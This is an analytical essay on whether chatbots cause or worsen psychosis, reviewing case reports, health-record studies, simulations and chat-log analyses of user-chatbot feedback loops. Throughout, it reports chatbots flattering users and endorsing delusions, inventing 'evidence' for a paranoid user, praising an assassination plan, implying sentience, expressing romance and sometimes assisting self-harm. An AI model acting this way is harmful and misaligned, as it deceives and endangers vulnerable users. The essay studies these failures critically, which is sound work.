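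The courts have not yet settled the matter. The coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare with the claims that states had recently settled with Meta. If a case reaches a jury, the words "in whole or in part" may matter a lot, because California allows juries to divide responsibility between a company and the person it harmed. Jurors may then have to assign percentages to something that can't be divided into shares in the two-variable model.

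### How many would fall ill anyway

Among a billion ChatGPT users, some are certain to have a first psychotic episode that only coincides with their use of it. About 2–3% of people in the UK and Australia experience psychosis at some point in their lives, according to the University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients 'living in metaphor'*. If the middle figure, 2.5%, holds for ChatGPT's users, 25 million of them would have a first episode at some time. Spread evenly over 60 years, that is about 420,000 a year, or 8,000 a week. The true number may be higher, since first episodes commonly occur between the ages of 16 and 30.

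So even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody, thousands of its regular users would have a first psychotic episode each week. If just one in a hundred of them had been discussing their new ideas with it, there would be 80 alarming transcripts a week. This is probably the best argument for the view, and no single transcript can refute it, however disturbing.

The same arithmetic also shows how much harm could go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, there would be 800 extra cases a week, or more than 40,000 a year. Collecting case reports would not reveal the extra cases, because they would look just like the other 8,000 each week.

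OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania doesn't help much here, because it includes people who have been ill for years and comes with no figure for people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so as ChatGPT gains users, some of their conversations will involve it. It also warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 users in every 10,000, they would make up most of the 7 in 10,000 that OpenAI estimates.

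### What health records show

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in doctors' notes on patients with a psychotic disorder and sorted the 73 they found into three groups.

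| | Chatbot use worsened the psychosis | AI in the delusion, no recorded chatbot use | Harmless chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 22 (79%) | 16 (94%) |

The middle group matches the older pattern, since these patients had delusions about AI much as earlier patients had them about radio. This group was as large as the first, whose chatbot use had made them worse. If chatbots only supplied the content of delusions, one would expect the two groups to look alike, but first episodes were about twice as common in the first group. Age may explain part of this difference, since younger people are more likely to be having a first episode and perhaps also to use chatbots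 heavily. It can't easily explain all of it, because the patients with harmless use were nearly as young and few of them were in a first episode.

Another explanation is that the illness came first and led to the chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) calls it "equally plausible" that existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which makes the condition worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) notes that people in the early stages of a first episode often type questions about their strange experiences into search engines. Some may now ask chatbots these questions instead.

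Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18, set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three, and become the object of the delusion in six. One case fitted no category. So in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes, the chatbot had not set off new symptoms in a healthy person. This favours the view that the user's condition comes first, but less than it seems to, because "amplified" covers both symptoms that might have grown without the chatbot, as with C, and symptoms that might have faded without it, as with B.

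The timing doesn't settle much either. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But more than half of the period searched falls after that date, and ChatGPT gained many users during that time. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. They also suggest that their overall rate, 0.013% of patients, agrees with OpenAI's 0.07%. The resemblance means little, because their rate is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded, over three years, that a chatbot had made them worse, while OpenAI's is the share of users who show symptoms in a given week.

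A Danish review found something similar. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that, among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients whose records were searched, 38 appeared to have been harmed by using chatbots. For 11 of them, the main problem was delusions. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, believes the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg" because doctors weren't routinely asking about chatbots. Østergaard also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots, as someone who suspected a panic would predict. The records can't show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis in general cannot establish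 that chatbots cause or worsen it.

### A patient with two episodes

Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a reaction often stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away. If the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, they become more confident that the drug is the cause. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented patient who went through something close to this by accident. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had a history of depression and anxiety but had never had psychosis or mania. She took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours on call without proper sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

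ChatGPT first told her it could never replace him. As she pressed it through another sleepless night, it listed traces of him online and said "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It also told her "You're not crazy" and that she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in hospital, believing she could communicate with him. She recovered with antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

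Three months later the delusion came back. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep on a flight and returned to long conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and had given her little encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode supports the idea that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode.

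Both readings are reasonable, because medication, stimulants, sleep and chatbot use all changed at about the same time. Recovery after stopping chatbot use would be strong evidence of the chatbot's role only if little else had changed. Brooks's case comes closer to meeting that condition, since he gave up his belief when he read a reply from Gemini, which is hard to explain if an illness was simply running its course. But his therapist did not think he was clinically delusional, so his recovery may be weak evidence about patients like Ms. A. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes another patient, whose mania followed drug use, and concludes that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause.

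Some of these other factors aren't independent of the chatbot. Ms. A stayed up the first night working and the second using ChatGPT. Brooks also slept little during his weeks of heaviest use. Counting lost sleep as the user's own risk factor therefore understates the chatbot's role.

*Ever-present threats from information technology* (2014) found that almost all reported cases of internet delusions involved people who knew little about the technology. Ms. A, by contrast, had worked with language models and understood how they operate. Pierre and colleagues nevertheless list better "AI literacy" among the possible means of prevention, and the psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla objected in a letter to the journal that this deflects responsibility. Ms. A's case gives the objection some support, as does mathematical work suggesting that even an ideally rational user could spiral into delusion.

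### Predisposition and trigger

The stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977, is a standard model in psychiatry. It holds that psychosis begins when a person faces more stress than their vulnerability lets them cope with. The vulnerability may come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, Hudon and Stip (2025) treat the chatbot as a new source of stress. It is available all night, can draw people away from friends who would disagree with them, and tends to confirm frightening or grandiose interpretations. Hudon and Stip present this as a hypothesis and make no causal claim.

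In the model, a person becomes unwell only if they are vulnerable and under enough stress. The need for vulnerability seems to support the view that the harm starts with the user. But because stress is also needed, the claim that "they would have become unwell anyway" assumes that something else would have set off the illness.

Suppose that psychosis begins when vulnerability and stress add up to 1, and that heavy chatbot use contributes 0.3 (these numbers are invented). Someone with a vulnerability of 0.9 needs only 0.1 more, which a bad week at work might add, so the chatbot brings the illness forward by a few weeks. Someone at 0.7 needs the full 0.3, and if only a bereavement would otherwise add that much, they might have stayed well for decades. Both would have risk factors in their medical records, and a court could hear the same defence about either of them.

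Hudon and Stip propose testing whether the effect of chatbot use depends on vulnerability. The table compares the possible answers, using invented numbers of first episodes per 100,000 people a year.

| | Low vulnerability, light use | Low vulnerability, heavy use | High vulnerability, light use | High vulnerability, heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots have no effect | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
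| Chatbots add the same risk for everyone | 20 | 70 | 200 | 250 |
| Chatbots act only on a predisposition | 20 | 20 | 200 | 400 |

The first row is the strong form of the view, in which the chatbot's presence is a coincidence. The last row is the stress-vulnerability model, in which the 200 extra cases require both a vulnerable person and a chatbot. Researchers would have to record people's chatbot use before any symptoms appeared. Otherwise, people already falling ill and talking to chatbots all night would be counted in the last column, and the first row would look like the third.

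The last row favours a joint explanation over one based only on the user, but it doesn't require a feedback loop. In its simplest form, the model treats stress as coming from outside, like a bereavement, which doesn't become more severe because the mourner has started to believe something false. But a chatbot's replies change with what the user believes, and the number of hours the user spends reading them may change too. Hudon and Stip describe a "pathogenic loop" between a user who attributes a mind to the chatbot and replies that confirm it. In such a loop, vulnerability and stress can't simply be measured separately and added up, because each changes the other as the conversation goes on.

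## The view that safety belongs to the pair

People who hold the third view think that a delusional spiral grows out of the way the user and the chatbot respond to each other, so anyone who studies only one of them will miss it. They consider Brooks's case typical. He did not come to ChatGPT with a theory of mathematics, and ChatGPT would not have offered one to a stranger who asked about pi.

Sebastian Dohnány, Matthew Nour and colleagues made a detailed case for this view in *Technological folie à deux*, which appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in Nature Mental Health in March 2026. They argue that human and chatbot tendencies combine to create risks "that neither humans nor chatbots would generate alone". Nour and a co-author treat patients in British clinics, where they have seen people with emerging psychosis and mania whose chatbot use resembled the cases reported in the press.

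### How each round prepares the next

On the human side, Dohnány and colleagues start with confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to information that fits one's existing beliefs. Motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a comforting conclusion, has a similar effect. People also anthropomorphise, attributing intentions and feelings to things that may have none. On the chatbot's side, they list sycophancy and role-play, the ability to take on whatever character seems to fit the conversation.

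Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their colleagues went to lunch without them, probably on purpose. A sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user gives most weight to the part of the reply that agrees, and the reply sounds like the opinion of a well-informed outsider. A person's confident tone is a useful clue to how much they know, but a chatbot can sound just as confident when it is wrong. The user's next message therefore states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot adapts to this message, which is now part of its context, by responding as the confidant of a person with hostile colleagues.

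The user's attachment to the chatbot grows along with the suspicion. A user who feels understood is less likely to question the next reply, which in the two-variable model means that *b* rises during the conversation. They may also spend less time with people who would have doubted the story. If they object to a sensible correction, the chatbot may withdraw it, because chatbots tend to back down too easily when challenged. Later work with simulated users calls similar cycles "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops".

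The evidence for these steps is uneven. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people tend to communicate with interactive technology as if it were human, even when they know it isn't. But Dohnány and colleagues concede that little direct evidence shows anthropomorphism makes people easier to persuade. They cite a study using general knowledge questions, in which users' changes of mind depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. Someone who sees the chatbot as a very good reference source, and not as a person, could probably still enter the loop.

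### The comparison with folie à deux

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In the classic description by the psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them who is not psychotic. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, think this fits chatbots badly. If the chatbot passes on the delusion, the comparison attributes psychosis to a machine and treats the user as the healthy partner, when the user may be seriously ill. The two main diagnostic manuals also no longer list folie à deux as a separate disorder.

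The comparison also assumes that one partner has a delusion before the other does. Sometimes the user does, but in Brooks's case neither he nor the chatbot at first endorsed the idea that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. A user also has far more control over a chatbot than over a relative. Someone who dislikes a sceptical reply can keep changing the instructions or opening new chats until the replies are more agreeable.

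Dohnány and colleagues use the term more loosely, for two parties who reinforce the same delusion, and claim only a resemblance in extreme cases. In this looser sense, the comparison captures the lack of anyone in the conversation who might disagree, but it doesn't explain how the belief forms.

### Two copies of one model

To test whether a user and a chatbot influence each other, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, talk for ten turns, one playing the user and the other the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user complaining about lunch. The researchers instructed the simulated user to show one of several levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The researchers ran ten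 conversations for each pairing of paranoia level and character, 300 in all.

The researchers then tested whether one side's paranoia predicted paranoia in the other's next message, after allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier level. It did in both directions, with an effect of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. An effect of 1 would mean that a rise on one side predicted an equal rise on the other.

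These effects correspond loosely to *e* and *b* in the two-variable model, and they are close to the values for user A, 0.4 and 0.3, whose belief died out. Influence in both directions creates a loop, but whether the loop amplifies paranoia also depends on each party's self-influence, *a* and *d*. If *a* and *d* were equal, they would have to exceed about 0.59 for paranoia to keep growing. The researchers illustrate amplification with a pairing in which paranoia did rise, but the two effects alone are also consistent with a conversation in which paranoia falls.

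A larger problem is that the experiment included no people. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that it can reveal little about human thinking. A language model playing a user has had the same training as one playing a chatbot, so the 0.374 may partly measure sycophancy in the "user". The researchers also prescribed the chatbot's characters, as examples of what a long conversation might lead to. The simulation therefore can't show that a chatbot that starts as an ordinary assistant would come to reinforce paranoia. It is better evidence for belief mirroring.

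### The amplification spiral

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) look more closely at what the chatbot contributes. They suggest that three features of chatbots combine to produce an "amplification spiral", a term they took from people who had experienced it. The features include sycophancy and linguistic alignment, the tendency to pick up a user's vocabulary and sentence structure. They cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's style gradually.

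The remaining feature, which they call hyperpersonalised generation, is that the chatbot produces new material from a user's own history and ideas. Their example comes from the chats of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Soelberg asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A merely sycophantic reply would have told him that he was right to be suspicious, whereas this one gave him apparent evidence about people in his life.

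The two-variable model can't represent this difference, because *c* measures only how strongly a reply endorses a belief. "You may well be right" and a list of invented findings could have the same *c*, but the list gives the user much more to think about after closing the app. An evaluation that scored only agreement would not detect this difference either.

Augustin and colleagues describe their account as a model of a process, not of risk. It doesn't explain why most people who talk to the same chatbots stay well, so they add factors on the user's side, such as lost sleep, drug use and isolation. They also expect the process to differ between people who already have a psychotic illness and people who were healthy. For the healthy group, they think a better comparison is how people come to believe conspiracy theories or join cults. They note that no reported case has established that a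 chatbot caused a delusion.

All three features belong to the chatbot, so a developer could accept the whole account and still conclude that only the model needs fixing. Explaining the harm as a product of the interaction doesn't require a remedy that involves both parties.

### Delusions spread across person and machine

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of Star Wars. In the preceding weeks he had discussed his plan with Sarai, his chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. An assessment after his arrest found that he was psychotic.

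Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that Chail's delusion was distributed across him and the chatbot. Osler builds on a 1998 thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the job that memory does for other people, so it is part of Otto's mind. According to Osler, the more a person trusts and relies on a tool, and the more the tool is adapted to them, the more their thinking is spread across both. Sarai, the chatbot, was always on Chail's phone, responded to his own ideas and helped him develop the plan.

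People rely on others to confirm what is real, as when someone hears a ringing noise and asks their partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot, unlike a notebook, can also seem to give this confirmation. When Chail asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it replied "Absolutely I do". Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler speculates that Sarai's apparent participation helped Chail to act on his.

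This account also suggests why better fact-checking may not be enough. A chatbot usually knows only what the user tells it about their life. In Osler's example, she asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that she says her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the vault as real and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. It has no way to find out whether the inheritance exists.

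The claim that the delusion itself extends beyond the person is harder to accept. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) compares drawing boundaries this way to counting the bread as part of a toaster's state. It argues that if a mind did depend on scattered parts, those parts would make up an extended body, and the mental states would still be inside it. Brooks's recovery also counts against the literal claim. His belief ended when he read Gemini's verdict, although his conversation with ChatGPT was still there in full. Osler could reply that trust was part of what joined Brooks to the chatbot, so the shared belief ended when the trust did. But this reply makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Osler offers those who reject distributed minds a weaker claim, that such conversations can change people's grasp of reality over time.

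Nielsen and Osler add that the change need not involve a false belief. They describe an "existential drift", in which a person's world becomes increasingly private, but they still feel part of a shared one because something keeps answering them. If they are right, a conversational safety property that only rules out strengthening a user's false beliefs is too narrow. It isn't obvious, though, what in a transcript would reveal the drift.

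### What "joint" can mean

People who say the harm is joint may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim may be that both parties cause the harm, so changing either one would have prevented it. This is true of user B with the mirroring chatbot. It can also be true without any feedback, as when a cook serves nuts to a guest who is allergic to them. The best test is to change one party's behaviour while keeping the other's the same, for example by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable chatbot.

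A different claim is that predicting the harm requires knowing about both parties. The two-way pattern that Mehta and colleagues found in chat logs is evidence about prediction. They point out that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for causal influence. For example, if a user slept badly for a week, both sides' messages might become stranger. If the chatbot's messages changed slightly earlier, they would predict the user's without causing them.

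A researcher who had measured B's *a* and *b* in one laboratory and the chatbot's *d* and *e* in another could calculate what would happen when the two met, but only if the numbers stayed the same. B might have *b* = 0.45 with a warm chatbot that remembers B's name and 0.2 with a dry one. With *b* at 0.2, the loop gain would be only 0.8 even with the mirroring chatbot, and the belief would fade. If trust depends this much on the particular chatbot, the researcher has to observe the two together.

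Prediction gets even harder if users react to disagreement in opposite ways. A new user, D, has a negative *b* because D distrusts the chatbot so much that its disagreement strengthens D's belief, much as someone who suspects a cover-up may take a denial as proof. The table compares D with C, whose belief grows without help but who listens to the chatbot. The numbers are again invented, with *d* = 0.5 throughout.

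| Growth factor per turn | Chatbot that mirrors a little (*e* = 0.1) | Chatbot that pushes back (*e* = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| C (*a* = 1.05, *b* = 0.45) | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| D (*a* = 0.95, *b* = −0.45) | 0.80 | 1.03 |

The chatbot that pushes back is safer for C and more dangerous for D, so which chatbot is safer depends on who is using it. C's belief stops growing only if *e* is below −0.056, and D's only if *e* is above −0.056, so no fixed value stops both. Real users like D probably exist. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and Augustin and colleagues cite research in which clinicians dealing with a crisis mainly asked about the belief and its effects, and questioned its truth less.

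Someone who thinks safety belongs to the model can reasonably reply that a chatbot doesn't need a fixed *e*. If it could recognise after a few turns that disagreement was making D more certain, it might stop arguing with D but continue to argue with C. It could then meet a safety limit for both. Meeting that limit would be a property of the model, although one could see it only by testing the model with different users.

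The most ambitious claim is that the harm is literally a property of the pair. Any growth factor in the table is a property of the pair in a modest sense, because it describes a user and a chatbot together, as a distance describes two towns. Osler makes the much stronger claim that a delusion can be spread across a person and a machine. One can accept the modest version without accepting Osler's, which, even if true, would not change how a researcher designs a safety test.

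### Whether anyone is still responsible

An account that attributes an outcome to several causes could divide responsibility so widely that nobody has to act. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows how a company might use such an account.

But responsibility doesn't have to be divided the way causation is. A confidence trick requires both a swindler and somebody who believes the story, but few people would say the victim is half to blame. What each party knew and could have changed matters more, and a company knows more and can change more than a user like Brooks. Nielsen and Osler stress that the tone, persona and memory of a companion chatbot are design choices. A company that knows about feedback loops also finds it harder to claim that the result was unforeseeable.

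Dohnány and colleagues divide responsibility among several parties. Developers should test their chatbots with simulated patients, watch for problems after release and put safety first when deciding how much a product should act like a companion. Regulators could set up a central place to report harm, modelled on the British "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. The preprint of *Technological folie à deux* also lists questions for doctors to ask patients, such as "Has the chatbot confirmed unusual experiences or beliefs that others have questioned?" It discloses that Nour works at Microsoft AI and two other authors at Google DeepMind, but its recommendations for developers are still demanding.

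Users' preferences complicate this. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable when it released GPT-5, after public criticism, and made it friendlier again within weeks because users found it cold. Users helped bring about the second change, but OpenAI still made the decision. Nielsen and Osler reject "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, but they see some value in the phrase because it puts pressure on companies.

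None of this gives a jury a correct percentage for dividing damages, so the jury will have to decide on other grounds, such as who could most easily have prevented the harm.

### Whether this is true of every product

One might also object that the safety of every product depends on its user. A ladder is safe for most people and dangerous for someone who is drunk, but nobody says we need a theory of the pair to understand ladders. This objection succeeds against the bare claim that harm has two causes. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a model property is also about how safety depends on the setting, which is true of many products.

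A ladder, however, doesn't change in response to the person climbing it, so an engineer can test it under a load and expect the result to hold for the next person. But a chatbot's behavior after 200 messages depends partly on the user, who wrote half of them.

Social media feeds and other people also adapt to us. Augustin and colleagues place chatbots at one end of a scale of how much a technology adapts to its user. A simple website shows everyone the same page, a social media feed selects existing posts for each user, and a chatbot writes something new for one person. Users also know, at least in part, that an algorithm chooses their feed, but the form of a conversation makes the algorithm easier to forget. Among people, a cult can sustain a delusion without computers. But friends get tired or irritated and may eventually disagree, and, as Osler points out, finding a cult takes some effort.

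So chatbots differ from some other influences in degree, and a social media feed may deserve the same kind of analysis. How much the analysis matters depends on how large *b* and *e* are in real conversations. If a chatbot's *e* turned out to be close to zero with nearly everyone, the comparison with the ladder would be fair.

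## What chat logs show about who influences whom

Two studies of nearly the same chat logs offer some of the best evidence on how users and chatbots influence each other when conversations go wrong. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, counted what each side wrote. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how well each message predicted later messages.

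### The logs of 19 people

The logs came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Between September 2025 and January 2026, some uploaded their chats through an online survey, and others gave them to the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Allan Brooks helped the researchers reach participants. The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, leaving 19 people with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the messages whose model is known were exchanged with GPT-4o. Two participants account for 48% of the messages, and five others supplied only one conversation each.

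Neither the user nor the chatbot is consistently to blame in the researchers' short case summaries. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A third asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the answer into one conversation after another until the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had experienced such spirals. Moore and colleagues report that participants' interview accounts agreed with their chat logs.

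The researchers had too many messages to label by hand, so they wrote descriptions of 28 things a message might do, such as endorse a delusion or express romantic interest, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model score every message against them. To check the results, three people judged each of 20 messages per label, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. The table shows how often some of the labels occurred, averaged over participants, and how many of the flagged messages in the check were accepted by a majority of the judges.

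| Label | Share of that party's messages | Flagged messages that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
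| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The frequencies are probably too high. Over all 28 labels, Gemini flagged 49 of the 280 randomly drawn messages, and people accepted only 19. It also missed 6 that people would have flagged, so it flagged about twice as many messages as they would have. The figure for grand significance looks especially doubtful, but the one for chatbots implying sentience holds up well.

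Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm within three messages in 56.4% of the suicidal cases and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. It discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the violent cases. The labels for the chatbot's replies are weaker evidence, because people accepted only three of the ten messages that Gemini had flagged as discouraging self-directed or outward violence in the second group.

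### Romance, sentience and long conversations

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient. "Usual" here means the average over all the logs, including conversations about work or physics, so some of the increase must come from the difference between romantic conversations and other ones.

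Expressions of romantic interest by either party, and messages in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient, were also more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through. When either party had expressed romantic interest, more than twice as many messages followed, on average, as when neither had. When the chatbot had implied that it was sentient, over 50% more followed. Moore and colleagues suggest that these subjects may keep people talking, or may come up because people talk for so long.

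The method can't show whether a declaration of love kept a user talking or came up because the conversation was already going to be long. Halfway through a conversation, the number of messages still to come is half the total, so comparing messages at the same relative position amounts to comparing the total lengths of conversations. Either explanation would give the same result. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic interest or misrepresenting their sentience. There may be good reasons to do that, but this comparison doesn't show that it would shorten conversations.

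Moore gave the press a cautious summary, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

### Four pathways with fading influence

Mehta and colleagues used 390,447 of these messages and only the labels for endorsing a delusion. Their model has the same four pathways as the two-variable model: belief mirroring (user to chatbot), belief reinforcement (chatbot to user) and each party's self-influence. Unlike the two-variable model, it gives every message an influence that fades over several turns. The researchers estimated from the logs how strong this influence was and how quickly it faded.

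Each pathway has a running total, *z*, which starts at zero in every conversation. Before each message from the party being influenced, the total changes according to the rule

*z*ₜ = exp(−λ) · (*z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the number of new messages on that pathway that endorsed a delusion, and λ is the rate of fading. The model then predicts the next message. For a user's message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁·*z*₁ + β₂·*z*₂,

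where *z*₁ is the total from the chatbot's messages and *z*₂ the total from the user's own. The baseline α and the strengths β can differ between participants. The chatbot's messages have an equation of the same form.

For an average participant, if a user endorses a delusion once in a conversation that has contained none, the chance that the chatbot's next reply will endorse one rises from 7% to 21%. The 7% corresponds to the chatbot's baseline log-odds of −2.57. The mirroring strength is 5.68, but the rule applies the fading once before the message has any effect. With λ at 1.51, the fraction of the strength that remains is exp(−1.51), or 0.22, which adds 1.25 to the log-odds. If instead the chatbot endorses a delusion once, the chance that the user's next message will do so rises from 5% to 8%.

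The table gives the average strengths and half-lives that Mehta and colleagues estimated, and what the formula implies for a single delusional message. A "turn" is one message by the party being influenced.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect on 1st message | On 2nd | On 3rd | Total over all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
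| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

The user's influence on the chatbot starts out larger but fades faster. The user's influence, 5.68·exp(−1.51*n*), equals the chatbot's, 1.25·exp(−0.86*n*), at *n* = 2.3, so the user's is larger through the second message and the chatbot's is larger from the third. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, immediate shifts and that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence.

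The user's influence on the chatbot fades faster than the chatbot's influence on the user, but one delusional message from the user still has nearly twice as much total effect over all later messages as one from the chatbot. The chatbot's influence is the larger of the two by the third message, when both have almost gone. At that point, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the odds of one from the user by about 10%, while a delusional message from the user raises the odds of one from the chatbot by about 6%.

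Users also differed in how much the chatbot seemed to influence them. The strength of belief reinforcement averaged 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so about two thirds of people like these would fall between 0.63 and 1.87. This is a threefold range, although 19 people are too few to measure it well. The variation gives some support to the view that safety depends on the user, since most participants whose model is known had mainly used GPT-4o.

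### Why the chatbot's influence on itself is largest

The table shows the effect of one message, but influence builds up when delusional messages follow each other closely, so Mehta and colleagues calculated each pathway's influence at every point in the logs. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. It added an average of 1.09 to the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the next reply will endorse a delusion. The user's self-influence added 0.39, belief reinforcement 0.38, and belief mirroring 0.24. In a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its self-influence raised the odds more than sevenfold.

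Much of this happens because a reply's effect on the chatbot fades slowly. A reply that endorses a delusion still has more than half its initial effect three replies later, so the effects of several such replies add up. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after it is pushed. They want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

But the user's self-influence is almost as strong as the chatbot's and fades almost as slowly, and the uncertainty ranges overlap on both measures. Chatbots and users differed more in how often they endorsed a delusion. Chatbots did so in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3%. Multiplying these shares by the totals in the table gives about 1.1 for the chatbot and 0.5 for the user, fairly close to the averages in the logs. If users had endorsed delusions as often as chatbots did, more than half of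 the gap would disappear.

The result arises because these chatbots produced more delusional messages than the people did, and each of those messages made further ones more likely. This explanation is partly circular, since a chatbot's influence on itself is one reason it produced so many. The result doesn't show that a chatbot is much more influenced by its earlier statements than a person is.

### Whether the loop amplifies

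All four influences were positive, so there is a feedback loop, at least in the fitted model. As with the simulated conversations described earlier, we can't tell from this whether the loop amplifies a belief or lets it die out.

Putting the average values back into the formulas, with each message's probability of endorsing a delusion in place of its label, gives a rough answer. Suppose the user and chatbot have been taking turns and every message so far has endorsed a delusion. The next user message then has about a 72% chance of endorsing one, and the next reply about 95%. Both chances then fall, settling at about 6% for the user and 12% for the chatbot. So with average values, the loop prolongs a delusional stretch but doesn't sustain it indefinitely.

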